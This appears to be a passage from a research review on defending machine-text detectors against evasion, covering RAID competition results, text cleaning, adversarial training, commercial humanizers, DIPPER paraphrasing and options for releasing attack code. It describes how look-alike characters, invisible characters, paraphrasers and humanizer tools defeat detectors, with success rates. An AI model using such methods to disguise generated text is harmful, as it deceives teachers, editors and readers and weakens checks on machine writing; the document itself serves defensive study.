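| 1-800-SHARED-TASKS | 57.1% | 51.4% | 3.0% | 57.1% | 50.6% | 53.5% |
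| CNLP-NITS-PP | 46.7% | 41.6% | 20.8% | 46.7% | 18.0% | 41.6% |
| Average of entries and baselines | 69.5% | 64.3% | 49.2% | 67.9% | 60.6% | 61.3% |

Leidos and Pangram tied for first place on attacked texts. Leidos used a small version of RoBERTa and corrected for the shortage of human texts in RAID. Pangram cleaned every text before scoring it. It also searched RAID for the machine texts its detector got most wrong, and retrained the detector on those texts and their human counterparts.

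Most of the winners' 26-point lead over Binoculars had little to do with attacks, since they were already 20 points ahead on unaltered text. That 20-point lead probably came from their training on RAID's generators and subjects, whereas Binoculars needs no training. Look-alike letters are the clearest case in which preparing for an attack could have helped, since Leidos led Binoculars by 60 points there. Its lead on synonyms was almost as large, but Shill and Nandi found that synonyms barely affect trained classifiers anyway.

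The organizers had no comparison group of teams without the attack code. The closest was 1-800-SHARED-TASKS, a team that trained on neither RAID nor its attacks and did no cleaning. Look-alike letters almost disabled its detector, but none of the other ten attacks lowered its score by more than seven points. So knowing the attacks in advance seems to have mattered most for look-alikes. Even for those, the teams may have learned as much from the attacked texts in RAID's training data as from the code.

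Having the attack code did not guarantee an effective detector. A team called Random built a component to recognize attacks, but its detector caught only 6.5% of the attacked texts, compared with the 5% that flagging texts at random would have caught.

On average, look-alike letters, paraphrase and synonyms were the hardest attacks to detect. Dugan and colleagues concluded that paraphrase and synonyms remain difficult even for builders who have the code. But the averages include the four baselines and several entries that did badly on unaltered text. The five leading entries, four by Leidos and one by Pangram, caught 98% of the texts with synonyms. Paraphrase lowered both winners' detection rates the most, but they still caught about 92% of the paraphrased texts.

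The organizers were cautious about these scores because entrants might have trained on some of the human test documents, and because they found accidental cues in RAID. For example, its generated recipes have numbered steps, while its human-written ones don't. When the organizers removed the most obvious cues and retrained a RoBERTa classifier, its score fell slightly, from 92.67 to 89.67. Less obvious cues may remain, however, and Dugan and colleagues said they could not yet tell how much such cues contributed to the high scores.

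### Cleaning the text before scoring

The CNLP-NITS-PP team's system first tried to recognize the attack and then normalized the text accordingly. It caught 46.7% of texts with invisible characters, extra spaces, extra paragraph breaks or altered capitals, the same share as with no attack. Normalization restored the detector's usual, mediocre performance against these attacks, but it helped much less against look-alike letters and paraphrase.

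Shill and Nandi measured how cleaning text affects nine detectors. Their program deletes invisible characters, replaces look-alike characters using a table of 47 pairs, and converts the remaining characters to a standard form. It exactly restored 97% of the texts with invisible characters. The log-probability detector flagged 98.5% of human-written texts with these characters before cleaning and 1.0% after.

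Cleaning therefore protects honest writers as well as exposing disguised machine text. Training on attacked machine texts alone could harm those writers, because a classifier may learn to treat invisible characters as a sign of machine writing. LuxVeri's competition entry, a RoBERTa classifier, caught 81.3% of unaltered machine texts and 100.0% of those with invisible characters. The published results don't include a separate false positive rate for human texts with the same characters, so it's unclear from them whether the classifier would have flagged those too.

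Look-alike letters are harder to clean up because the program needs a table of which characters to replace. Shill and Nandi matched their table to the substitutions in RAID's attack. They also tried a much larger table of 1,861 entries from Unicode, the international standard for text characters. It removed more of the look-alikes, but detection recovered no better, and four of the nine detectors flagged more unaltered human texts. The larger table changed characters in 15% of RAID's unaltered documents, compared with 3% for the smaller one, and it turned imitations of a capital "I" into a lowercase "L".

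Publishing attack code helps detector builders by showing them which letters an attack replaces. They can then build a small table that reverses those replacements with little damage to other texts, whereas a table covering every possible look-alike would damage more texts. But the small table gives no protection against characters it doesn't list.

It may also work less well outside English, the only language Shill and Nandi tested. A table that turns Cyrillic letters into Latin ones, for example, would garble genuine Russian. In *Authorship Obfuscation in Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detection* (2024), look-alike attacks succeeded up to 70% of the time in some languages.

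Extra spaces are easier to counter. When Shill and Nandi's program also reduced every run of spaces to one, all nine detectors recovered at least 90% of their usual detection rate. One flagged slightly more unaltered human texts as a result.

Cleaning had almost no effect on synonym substitution. On a measure of shared character sequences, texts with synonyms had a similarity to their originals of 0.689 before cleaning and 0.688 after.

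Shill and Nandi also tried paraphrasing every text before scoring it, a more drastic kind of cleaning. An attacker can tailor a text to a detector but can't control what a paraphraser will do to it afterwards. They produced five paraphrases of each of 100 human texts, 100 machine texts and the same machine texts after a paraphrase attack. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81 on the unattacked texts and from 0.96 to 0.77 on the attacked ones. The paraphraser had replaced much of the original style with its own, so human and machine texts became harder to tell apart.

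### Training on attacked texts

Adversarial training adds attacked texts to a detector's training data. The simplest method is to attack a fixed set of texts once. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that detectors trained this way don't perform well against unfamiliar attacks. The paper's own system, GREATER, trains a detector and an attack program together. The attack program identifies the words that most affect the detector's output and replaces a few of them to try to change the result. The detector is trained on the original and altered texts, and because both programs keep changing, it gets harder examples as it improves.

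Li and colleagues tested the detector on sixteen attacks. Ten alter text without consulting a detector, and six use a detector's responses or internal workings. On average, the attacks succeeded 5.53% of the time. At most one of the sixteen could have been used in training, so this is some evidence that the detector is robust to other attacks. But it beat the next best defence by only 0.67 percentage points. The attack program, which they also published, succeeded 96.58% of the time.

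TASTE, the multilingual detector, follows a similar plan, but its attack program replaces words with dictionary translations. The training also favors features that don't depend on the language. Li and colleagues report that TASTE reduced the average attack success rate by 3.8% across eight types of attack, and they claim that it is robust to unseen ones. The average doesn't show how well TASTE handled the attacks least like the one it trained on.

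Duan, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Fight Poison with Poison*, address the harder case of a builder who has only 32 to 256 labelled texts. Their system, REACT, uses a small language model as the attacker. For each rewrite, the model receives one example that a stand-in for the detector scores as very human and one that it scores as very machine-like. The detector, a RoBERTa classifier, trains on the rewrites, which then become possible examples for later rounds.

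None of the four test attacks was used in training. One replaced some of the words, another paraphrased texts with DIPPER, and a third translated texts into German and back. In the fourth, "Humanize", a much larger model, DeepSeek V3.2, rewrote texts using three pairs of human and machine examples. Humanize is fairly similar to REACT's own training attack, but the other three are less similar. No test used look-alike letters or invisible characters.

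The attack success rate against REACT averaged 10.04%, 3.66 points lower than against the best competing detector in each setting. It ranged from 0.44% on DetectRL to 22.89% on RAID. Duan and colleagues also trained a version on rewrites produced with a plain instruction, without the two examples. The table shows attack success on RAID for this version, REACT, and the same kind of classifier with no adversarial training.

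| Labelled RAID texts | No adversarial training | Plain rewrites | REACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 45.4% | 61.8% | 17.0% |
| 256 | 28.5% | 61.7% | 20.1% |

Training on the plain rewrites made the detector easier to fool than not training on any attack. Its accuracy on unaltered texts was slightly higher in both cases, so a builder who checked only that would have thought the training had helped. Access to an attack program is therefore not enough if the attack is weak or unlike what the detector will face.

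A detector can also achieve a low attack success rate by flagging more texts of every kind. Duan and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.5 and a test set of 1,000 human and 1,000 machine texts, so readers can estimate the false alarms from the accuracy and F1 scores. With 128 training texts from RAID, REACT flagged roughly 16% of the human texts and the ordinary classifier roughly 5%, so some of REACT's apparent robustness may come from flagging more texts. With 256 training texts, the estimates are about 7% for REACT and 10% for the ordinary classifier. REACT was still harder to fool, which is better evidence that adversarial training helped.

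### Attacks outside the training data

Every team in the competition knew the fixed list of attacks in advance. Dugan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results would extend to text from widely varied prompts and paraphrasers. They recommend testing detectors against prompts that ask a model to avoid detection and against humanizers, tools that rewrite machine text so that detectors classify it as human-written.

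Training a detector against one attack can leave it vulnerable to others. RADAR was trained against paraphrasing, which lowered its true positive rate only from 24% to 21% in Shill and Nandi's tests, but look-alike letters and invisible characters each lowered it to zero. Cleaning the text fixes both of those attacks, so a builder can combine it with training against paraphrasing, but only after learning that the detector is vulnerable to character changes.

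More natural rewriting is a bigger problem because it leaves nothing to clean. Duan and colleagues trained versions of RADAR and GREATER on 64 texts from RAID, and both fell close to chance under the "Humanize" attack. The tiny training set was part of the reason, since RADAR's accuracy was only 60–70% even on unaltered texts. GREATER's developers didn't design it for so few examples, so the result doesn't contradict their 5.53%, but it shows that adversarial training can fail badly when both the data and the attack change.

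*Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) trained language models to write in a more human style instead of editing their output. The training used relatively few examples, and detection dropped significantly for the detectors tested, including RADAR. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (2026) found that trained classifiers did very well on familiar kinds of text but much worse on others, and that simple changes of style could cause errors.

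Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *WAVEDETECT*, come closest to measuring what a builder gains and loses by training on published attacks. Their detector treats the probabilities of successive words as a signal and looks for patterns in how it rises and falls. They trained one version on nearly all of RAID, including the attacked texts, and another on a smaller part that excluded them. The table compares the two versions' AUROCs.

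| Test texts | Without attacked texts | With attacked texts |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back RAID texts | 0.836 | 0.979 |
| Medical and legal texts | 0.826 | 0.956 |
| GPT-4o | 0.854 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.877 | 0.818 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.784 | 0.739 |

The fuller training data helped on RAID and on unfamiliar subjects, but made the detector worse on three newer generators. Binoculars, with no training, beat the fully trained version on all three. Liu and colleagues suggest that the attacked texts blurred the difference between human and machine writing.

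That explanation is plausible, but the smaller training set also left out every text generated by random sampling, so the attacks may not have caused either the gains or the losses. The test on newer generators also didn't involve attacks. Builders could run a cleaner experiment with RAID's data by training the same detector twice, removing only one family of attacks the second time, and testing both versions on that family. With the attack code, they could then apply those attacks to text from current generators and see whether the detector trained on them keeps its advantage.

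## How public attack tools can be used to evade detectors

How much published attack code helps someone disguise a text depends on what they could already get elsewhere. Companies have offered rewriting services for this purpose since at least May 2023.

### What each artifact offers an evader

Someone passing off machine-written text as human writing needs a method that works on the reader's detector, often without knowing which one it is. The text also has to read well enough not to make a teacher or editor suspicious. Most people in this position have little technical skill and don't want to spend much money.

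Old perturbed texts are of little use to someone with a particular essay to hand in, but the scores published with them may be more useful. Each month the AI Humanizer Benchmark, a public leaderboard, runs 33 machine-written texts through commercial humanizers and publishes the rewrites with scores from seven commercial detectors. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) used the rewrites to check whether humanizers change facts. A customer could use the scores to choose which humanizer to buy.

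Scripts that swap letters or insert invisible characters need little computing power and are simple enough for a beginner to write without help, so publishing one adds very little. Normalizing the text also reverses most of their changes. Hidden characters found throughout an essay may be harder for the evader to explain than a high detector score. Synonym programs add no unusual characters for normalization to remove, but they barely affect trained classifiers, so the evader would have to know what kind of detector the reader uses.

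Trained rewriting models are more valuable because someone else has already paid for the training data and computing time. Running one costs almost nothing. Wang and colleagues tested a 12-billion-parameter humanizer that anyone can download, and their whole study, including 368 rewrites and the detector tests, cost about $0.65. The most compressed of the model's four versions did about as well as the full one. At roughly two bits per parameter, it would need three or four gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

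But a free rewriting model may not be effective. Wang and colleagues started with 92 passages written by US federal agencies. A chatbot had reworded each passage in typical chatbot style, and they ran these AI drafts through the humanizer. The table shows how many texts each detector caught at a 5% false positive rate (FPR). Jev is a general-purpose model that assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a question, in this case whether a human or an AI wrote the text.

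| Detector | AI drafts caught | Humanized drafts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73% | 57% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 8% | 20% |
| Binoculars | 5% | 8% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 4% | 20% |
| RADAR | 4% | 5% |

The humanizer helped only against Jev. Fast-DetectGPT and the RoBERTa classifier had missed nearly all the original drafts but caught more after the rewrite. Averaged over the first four detectors, the share of texts that escaped detection fell from about 77% to 74%, so someone who didn't know which of the four a reader used would have done slightly better to leave the draft alone. Wang and colleagues didn't test this humanizer's output on any commercial detectors, the kind students are most likely to face.

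For a single essay, testing privately with a detector's public weights has only a small advantage over using free detector websites. Students already edit drafts and check them on these websites until the text passes, according to *How Students Try to Avoid AI Detection* (2025), a blog post by Pangram, which sells a detector. However, passing one detector may be weak evidence that a text will pass another, and Turnitin's weights aren't public.

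Detector weights matter more to someone training a rewriting model, who may need many thousands of verdicts. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) of Pangram used their own detector's verdicts to train a rewriter against it, and the detector still caught 93.2% of the rewritten texts at its default threshold. This is reassuring, although a company attacking its own product has little incentive to find the best attack. Scoring code does not help an evader, and a threshold helps only someone who can also get the scores.

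### How DIPPER aged

In 2023, Krishna and colleagues publicly released the DIPPER paraphraser with a paper reporting that it could evade most detectors of the time while preserving a text's meaning. Shill and Nandi later tested nine detectors on DIPPER's output. The table gives the AUROC and the true positive rate (TPR) at a 1% false positive rate (FPR). "Log-rank" is a simple metric-based detector that uses how highly a language model ranks each word among the likely next words.

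| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after | TPR before | TPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 0.935 | 74% | 68% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.828 | 0.913 | 69% | 59% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 0.763 | 0.907 | 58% | 53% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 0.725 | 0.849 | 38% | 26% |
| Lastde | 0.840 | 0.814 | 41% | 18% |
| Average log-probability | 0.752 | 0.693 | 21% | 6% |
| Log-rank | 0.771 | 0.708 | 23% | 7% |
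| RADAR | 0.874 | 0.857 | 24% | 21% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0.724 | 0.814 | 23% | 19% |

Shill and Nandi conclude that paraphrasing "no longer evades most detectors". They point out that AUROC rose for five of the nine detectors, but three of those five are versions of Fast-DetectGPT that use different language models. All nine did worse in the last two columns, which are the ones that matter to an evader. Lastde would miss 59 of every 100 machine texts without DIPPER and 82 with it.

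The conclusion is fair for Binoculars, where the gain from paraphrasing is too small to rely on. The 95% confidence interval for the drop in its TPR is about 1 to 13 percentage points. The gain disappeared at a looser threshold in the 2025 competition on RAID, where Binoculars caught 80% of paraphrased texts and 79% of unaltered ones at a 5% FPR. The conclusion is too strong for Lastde and the two simplest detectors, which caught between half and three quarters fewer texts after paraphrasing.

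"No longer" also suggests a change over time, which the study didn't measure. Shill and Nandi ran the detectors on older RAID texts and did not include DetectGPT, the best-known metric-based detector from the year of DIPPER's release. DIPPER still easily defeats the simplest detectors, which use methods from 2019, so newer detectors probably account for much of the apparent improvement. But DIPPER also cut detections by more than half for Lastde, which dates from 2025.

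DIPPER also still worked against watermarks when Masrour and colleagues tested it. They generated 1,000 texts carrying SynthID, Google's watermark, and paraphrased them with DIPPER. At a 5% false positive rate, the share of texts with a detectable watermark fell from 87.6% to 5.4%. A watermark depends on the exact choice of words, so a paraphraser can erase it even if other detectors still flag the new wording as machine-written.

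Rewriting models built specifically for evasion still succeed against many detectors.

### The market for humanizers

Most people who want to disguise a text don't need research code, because they can use a humanizer website. Undetectable AI, one of the best known, opened to the public in May 2023. Researchers at Magna Græcia University in Italy tested it that summer on 20 abstracts that GPT-4 had reworded. One commercial detector identified the abstracts with 91% accuracy before Undetectable AI rewrote them and 28% after.

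The market has grown since then. *Triospect* (2026), a paper on a new detector, lists 16 commercial humanizing tools in an appendix, although three pairs share a web address and may not be separate services. Masrour and colleagues' January 2025 market survey found that two of the four most popular writing tools in OpenAI's store for customized chatbots were humanizers.

Humanizer companies advertise heavily to students. Entrepreneur's *Students Are Increasingly Using AI to Cheat*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, describes TikTok and YouTube videos that teach students to generate and disguise essays. It also describes "autotypers", programs that slowly type a finished essay into an online document, with pauses and corrections, so that the version history looks like real drafting. According to Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), only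 some of the videos are labeled as advertisements. The amount of advertising suggests that companies expect many customers, but it doesn't measure how many students use the tools.

These customers often get poor text. Masrour and colleagues graded 19 tools, including DIPPER and two ordinary writing assistants, on fluency and faithfulness to the original. They put eight in the top tier and seven in the bottom, where they found typos, invented citations and stray strings of characters. They also used GPT-4o to choose the more fluent of two versions of a text. It chose the humanized version 26% of the time for the top tier and less than 3% for the bottom.

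To find less visible errors, Wang and colleagues compared the names, numbers, dates and quoted phrases in the leaderboard's source texts with those in the October 2026 rewrites. Each of the 11 commercial tools changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the altered quotations were sample phrases rather than anyone's actual words, but when the researchers counted only names and numbers, ten of the 11 tools still altered them in at least a fifth of the documents. These rates are approximate because an automated checker did the comparison, other AI systems validated it, and each tool's rate is based on about 20 documents.

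Tom's Guide's *I tested popular AI humanizers* reports similar faults from a journalist's test, which ran an essay about dogs through several tools. The original said that people domesticated dogs thousands of years before they kept livestock. One tool's version said only that dogs "were around" before farming, which left out their domestication.

### How well commercial humanizers work

Two audits tested Pangram's technology and GPTZero on humanized text and got very different results. Masrour and colleagues ran the first on student essays, using the humanizers in their top tier. For the second, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, 2026) had an AI model rewrite academic abstracts, then ran the rewrites through Undetectable AI. The figures from the second audit are for abstracts from 2023 to 2025.

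| Test | Detector | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masrour and colleagues, 5% FPR | Pangram's research model | 100% | 98% |
| | GPTZero | 99.7% | 60% |
| | Binoculars | 94% | 28% |
| Karr and colleagues, threshold of 0.5 | Pangram 3.2 | 87% | 3% |
| | GPTZero | 62% | 4% |

Pangram gave Karr and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame access to its detector. Their result is hard to reconcile with a University of Chicago study by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas. According to MEXC News' *Students Use This “AI Humanizer” To Make ChatGPT Essays Undetectable*, that study found that Pangram was 96.7% accurate against evasion techniques, while leading competitors fell below 50%.

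The choice of humanizer could explain part of the gap. Masrour and colleagues left Undetectable AI out of their main test because its clumsy writing had put it in their bottom tier. The tool had reached version 11 by the time of the Notre Dame audit. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether its output still made sense, so some of the texts that escaped detection may have been too garbled to submit.

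On the leaderboard in October 2026, after the Notre Dame audit, seven commercial detectors gave Undetectable AI's rewrites an average "human" score of only 0.13, the lowest of the 11 tools. The highest average was 0.96. Detector companies may have become better at detecting Undetectable AI's rewrites since the audit, or the result may depend on the texts, the service's settings or the detectors used.

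Tools that alter more facts don't reliably evade detectors better. Wang and colleagues expected the tools that evaded detectors best to preserve the fewest details. They found a correlation in that direction (−0.46), but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.65 to 0.08, so it may be due to chance. Undetectable AI, for example, altered details in 55% of the documents but scored poorly on evasion.

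Detector companies respond by training on humanized text, as Masrour and colleagues did at Pangram. They bought basic subscriptions to humanizers and ran human-written and machine-written essays through them, so that the detector wouldn't learn to treat humanizing as proof of machine authorship. At the default threshold, the new model caught 97% of humanized machine texts, compared with 73% for a version without this training. But it also wrongly flagged 3.4% of human essays, compared with 0.27%.

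When Masrour and colleagues set both models to the same 5% false positive rate, the improvement shrank from 24 percentage points to less than three. Much of the gain at the default threshold therefore came from flagging more texts of every kind. The people harmed by this are mostly honest writers, who have no say in the tradeoff between catching more AI text and wrongly flagging more human text.

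### The Wikipedia guide

WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of Wikipedia editors, maintains a public guide to the signs of AI writing, such as vague praise and exaggerated claims of importance. In January 2026 the entrepreneur Siqi Chen released Humanizer, an add-on for Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code that instructs the model to avoid those signs. Humanizer uses 24 patterns from the guide, according to Open Source For You's *Claude Plugin Turns Wikipedia’s AI Tells Into Evasion Tools*.

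A developer turned the volunteers' published advice for spotting machine text into an add-on with instructions for disguising it. This shows how easily someone can reverse a public description of a detection method, though the result may not evade detectors. In Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* (2026), a reporter ran a passage of roughly 50 words through the add-on, and GPTZero still rated it 100% AI-written. The add-on also left the passage's dashes in, despite indicating that it would replace them.

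Tech Brew's verdict that the tool doesn't work rests on one short passage and one automated detector, GPTZero. The volunteers wrote the guide for people and never meant it to describe automated detectors. A better test would ask experienced Wikipedia editors to pick out articles that had been through the add-on, because they are the readers most likely to rely on the guide.

Even if the add-on fooled them, the guide would still have some value. The guide, as quoted in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025), describes common patterns on Wikipedia and warns that human writers use them too. An editor who treated the list as a strict test would accuse innocent people, with or without the add-on. The volunteers also need a shared list to coordinate their work, and they could hardly keep it secret on a website that anyone can edit.

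### What would happen without research code

Research releases do harm only if they enable people to evade detectors when they otherwise couldn't, or make evasion noticeably cheaper. One reason to think the effect is small is that commercial humanizers are already available. Another is that some humanizers are ordinary chatbots with extra instructions, which a company can set up without any research code. Masrour and colleagues got several humanizers to reveal their instructions, and one had simply told the model to rephrase text in a conversational tone.

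Some detectors also fail on text that nobody has tried to disguise. Wang and colleagues had two recent models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, rewrite 38 human-written passages from 2026 in deliberately stereotypical chatbot prose. The detectors Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT had AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39 on these texts, both worse than guessing. A student whose school used either detector might not need an attack tool. The sample is small and covers only official US prose, so the failure may be less severe for essays.

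Releases still make a difference. Unlike a customer of a commercial service, someone who downloads a model pays no fee, has no limit on how much they can rewrite, doesn't lose access if a service shuts down, and can adapt the model to a new detector. The main beneficiary may also be a company rather than a student, because a company can put a powerful published rewriting model behind a simple website and sell access to people who could never have run it themselves.

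Masrour and colleagues write that the DIPPER paper's findings "gave rise to an explosion" of humanizers, but they offer no data on which services used DIPPER or its methods. The dates are compatible with their claim, since the paper appeared in March 2023 and Undetectable AI opened in May, though two months is a short time to build a business. Companies also had good reason to sell humanizers regardless of the paper, because ChatGPT had become popular a few months earlier and schools were starting to use detectors.

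None of the audits and news reports described here traces an act of evasion to released research code, so how much that code contributes to evasion is unknown. It could contribute almost nothing, or many services could be using it, since their owners have no reason to disclose that.

Researchers could investigate this without the companies' help. Shill and Nandi suggest that DIPPER leaves its own signature on the text it rewrites. If so, researchers could train a classifier to recognize that signature, then look for it in the output of commercial humanizers and in student essays from before and after the release. The method would miss companies that had learned from DIPPER but trained their own models, but a clear match would still be better evidence than a sequence of dates.

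### The case for caution

Skilled attackers can usually write their own tools, so the strongest argument for withholding attack code is that publishing it helps people who can't. A student who couldn't train a rewriting model may be able to install a published one, and many more students can use a website built around it. Developers can't recall a model once people have copied it.

Schools and publishers can't fix a commercial detector themselves, so they have to wait, possibly for a long time, for the company to retrain it. Undetectable AI had been public for about three years when Karr and colleagues found that it defeated current versions of two leading detectors. A research group that publishes an effective attack can't ensure that every university's detector will be able to handle it even by the end of the academic year.

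The harm also falls on people who had no part in the decision. Honest students compete with cheaters for grades and places. Readers may get documents with altered names and numbers. When companies make their detectors more sensitive in response, more innocent writers face accusations, as the false positives in Pangram's experiment suggest.

Karr and colleagues describe a further unfairness. They had an AI model improve the wording of genuine abstracts from 2023 to 2025, as a stand-in for permitted help. Pangram flagged 80% of the edited abstracts and GPTZero 49%, while each flagged no more than 4% of the humanized AI rewrites. A student who openly used an approved writing aid could therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who hid a fully generated essay. The comparison exaggerates this unfairness somewhat, because the instructions asked for more human-sounding prose and didn't limit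 the model to correcting grammar.

Schools also can't easily rely on other evidence. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts and revision histories before accusing anyone, but an autotyper can fake a revision history. Asking students to explain their work makes cheating harder to hide, but it takes far more of a teacher's time.

### What secrecy would cost

If researchers kept their attacks private, universities would have to rely mainly on what detector companies tell them. A university that had read only Masrour and colleagues' own figures would have expected Pangram to catch nearly all humanized essays. It would not have known about the failures that the Notre Dame researchers later found, and might have given a low score more weight than it deserved. A student wrongly accused because of a high score would also have less independent evidence to cite in an appeal.

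This reply is weaker than it appears, though, because Karr and colleagues didn't need research code either; they used a commercial humanizer. The market for such tools reduces the added harm of releasing attack code, but also the added benefit, because anyone who wants to test a detector on humanized essays can buy the same service a student would use.

Public tools make it much easier to check a result afterwards than services like Undetectable AI do. The conflicting findings about Undetectable AI may never be resolved, because both the humanizer and the detectors keep changing. Wang and colleagues repeated their detector tests on the federal texts with a different graphics processor and got identical scores. For part of their test set, they made the AI drafts using instructions from a published program for training humanizers, which could also help someone build a new evasion service.

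The balance between reproducibility and misuse therefore depends on what is published. Withholding a letter-swapping script protects almost nobody and makes the experiment harder to repeat. Releasing a rewriting model already trained to defeat several current detectors is riskier, because the model would save an evasion company most of the work and could remain effective for months or years before schools had a defence.

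## Ways to release attack code and test data

A research team can limit what it releases. It can publish the altered texts but withhold the program that altered them, release a program without its trained model, or let an independent host run the tests. The table lists six options, starting with the most open. The paper is public in all six.

| What the team releases | Who can check the claim | What an evader gets | What it costs to run | How it can fail |
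|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Anyone, on old and new texts | A working tool | Little beyond storage | Nobody can recall the tool |
| Data, with attack code on request | Anyone on the published texts, approved people on new ones | Examples of attacked texts | Time to vet each request | Replies stop, or a recipient leaks the code |
| Code, without the trained rewriting model | Anyone who can train a similar model | A recipe that needs computing power | Little | Someone trains a copy and shares it |
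| Everything, after warning detector companies | Nobody at first, then anyone | The same tool, some months later | Waiting and correspondence | The tool leaks early, or the companies do nothing |
| Scores only, from tests that a host runs | The host, and entrants through their results | Very little | Servers, staff and new test texts | The host makes mistakes or closes |
| Nothing | Only the team | The description in the paper | Nothing | Errors go unnoticed |

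### Where each option breaks down

Full release lets outsiders find faults in an attack as well as in a detector. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organizers of a detection competition ran the DIPPER paraphraser from its published code and weights. Its output often contained long strings of spaces and punctuation marks, and sometimes broke down into what looked like random tokens. The organizers tried two versions of the model and various settings without getting satisfactory text. If DIPPER's developers had kept the model private, readers would have had only the developers' own account of the quality of its output.

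Release on request has a precedent in Grover, a 2019 language model that researchers built to generate fake news so that they could study it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) reports that Grover's developers published the code but asked other researchers to email them for the larger models, which they made public several months later. Whoever handles such requests needs a way to judge applicants, because companies that sell detectors and companies that sell humanizers would want the same attack program, and either could ask an academic to apply. Legal agreements offer more protection but take longer. OpenAI signed agreements or set up restricted access for four research organizations that wanted to study GPT-2, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that this took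 extensive negotiation.

Withholding a trained model works best when training is expensive. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that published weights most help people who can't afford to train a model themselves. But training can be cheap, and the evasive models in *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* needed relatively few examples. If a team published the code and examples for such a model and withheld only the weights, an evader would need only some computing time to reproduce it. Other researchers could train a similar model, but they couldn't repeat the original experiment exactly.

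Delayed release comes from computer security, where researchers often tell a software company about a flaw before telling the public. The company can usually write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. A detector company might block a character attack that quickly, but to counter a new rewriting model it may have to collect texts, retrain its detector and check that false alarms haven't risen. It's also unclear whom to warn, because many companies sell detectors and some downloadable ones may no longer have a maintainer.

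A delay also fails if someone leaks the material. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online before releasing the weights. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### RAID's hidden labels

A held-back test set is meant to guard against developers rather than evaders, because developers who know the correct answers can tune a detector to them, deliberately or not. RAID therefore set aside 200 human documents from each of its eight sources, along with all the machine texts based on them, and kept the labels private.

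To enter the RAID leaderboard, a developer runs a detector on the test texts and submits the scores and a description of the detector in a pull request, which is a proposal to add files to a public code repository. RAID's bot checks the scores against the hidden labels, and then a maintainer approves the request. The leaderboard has separate sections for developers who say they trained on RAID and those who say they didn't, so that readers can tell which detectors were tested on unfamiliar material.

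Dugan and colleagues have described RAID's test set in two ways. In their 2024 paper, they said that they would release 10% of the dataset without labels. In their 2025 competition report, they wrote that the test set had not been publicly released and that all its machine-written text was hidden. The first description fits how the leaderboard works, since entrants need the texts to score them, and the RAID software page has a download link for them. The 2025 report may mean only that nobody had released the texts together with their labels.

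The difference matters because these labels are easy to guess. The test set has 34 machine texts for every human one, so a developer who labelled every text "machine" and trained on the result would have 97% of the labels right. The human texts come from public collections, where a developer could look them up. The 2025 report argues that leaked human documents would do limited harm because the machine texts were hidden, but that argument doesn't hold if the entrants had the machine texts. There is no evidence that anyone cheated this way.

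RAID also relies on the honesty of its entrants. Its organizers don't run the detectors, so they can't confirm that a file of scores came from the detector named in the entry, or that its developer didn't train on RAID. Developers can enter several detectors at once and see detailed results for each, so someone who kept adjusting and resubmitting a detector could gradually fit it to the hidden labels. The score files are public, though, so anyone can compare how two detectors rated the same text.

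Dugan and colleagues warned in 2024 that a public test of robustness to unfamiliar text is "an inherently limited one". They expected developers to specialize in the kinds of robustness that their RAID benchmark covers. They also expected detectors to overfit, scoring higher on RAID than on other text, even if nobody trained on its examples. The inflated accuracy claims that RAID was meant to correct would then return. The team hoped that regular new versions and private test data would limit the problem.

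Private labels make it harder for a detector to succeed by memorizing particular documents. But RAID's hidden texts come from the same eleven generators and use the same eleven attacks as its training texts, so a detector that recognizes only those will still get a high score.

### Running the detectors at PAN

PAN, a workshop series on authorship analysis, withholds its test texts and some of the methods used to make them. Entrants in most of its competitions submit software through the TIRA platform. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,100 such submissions since 2012. PAN's AI-detection competition is called Voight-Kampff.

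Entrants package their detector in a container, which includes everything the program needs, and the organizers run it on the test texts. According to PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026), the container must work without network access, and the detector must judge each text without using the rest of the test set.

| | RAID leaderboard | Voight-Kampff on TIRA |
|---|---|---|
| What the entrant sends | Scores | The detector |
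| Can the entrant read the test texts? | Yes | No |
| Can the organizers run the detector on new texts later? | No | Yes |
| Can a detector call an outside service? | Yes | No |

The last row shows a real disadvantage for PAN, because many people use commercial detectors that run only on the companies' own servers. These companies can enter RAID without sharing their models, but would have to hand over complete working copies to enter Voight-Kampff.

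In the 2025 edition, 24 teams submitted detectors for the main task. Participants in a partner workshop, ELOQUENT, tried to evade these detectors with machine-generated texts based on summaries of 22 human-written texts. The PAN organizers also added surprise texts, including some by two OpenAI models that were missing from the training data and some by models told to write like a seven-year-old.

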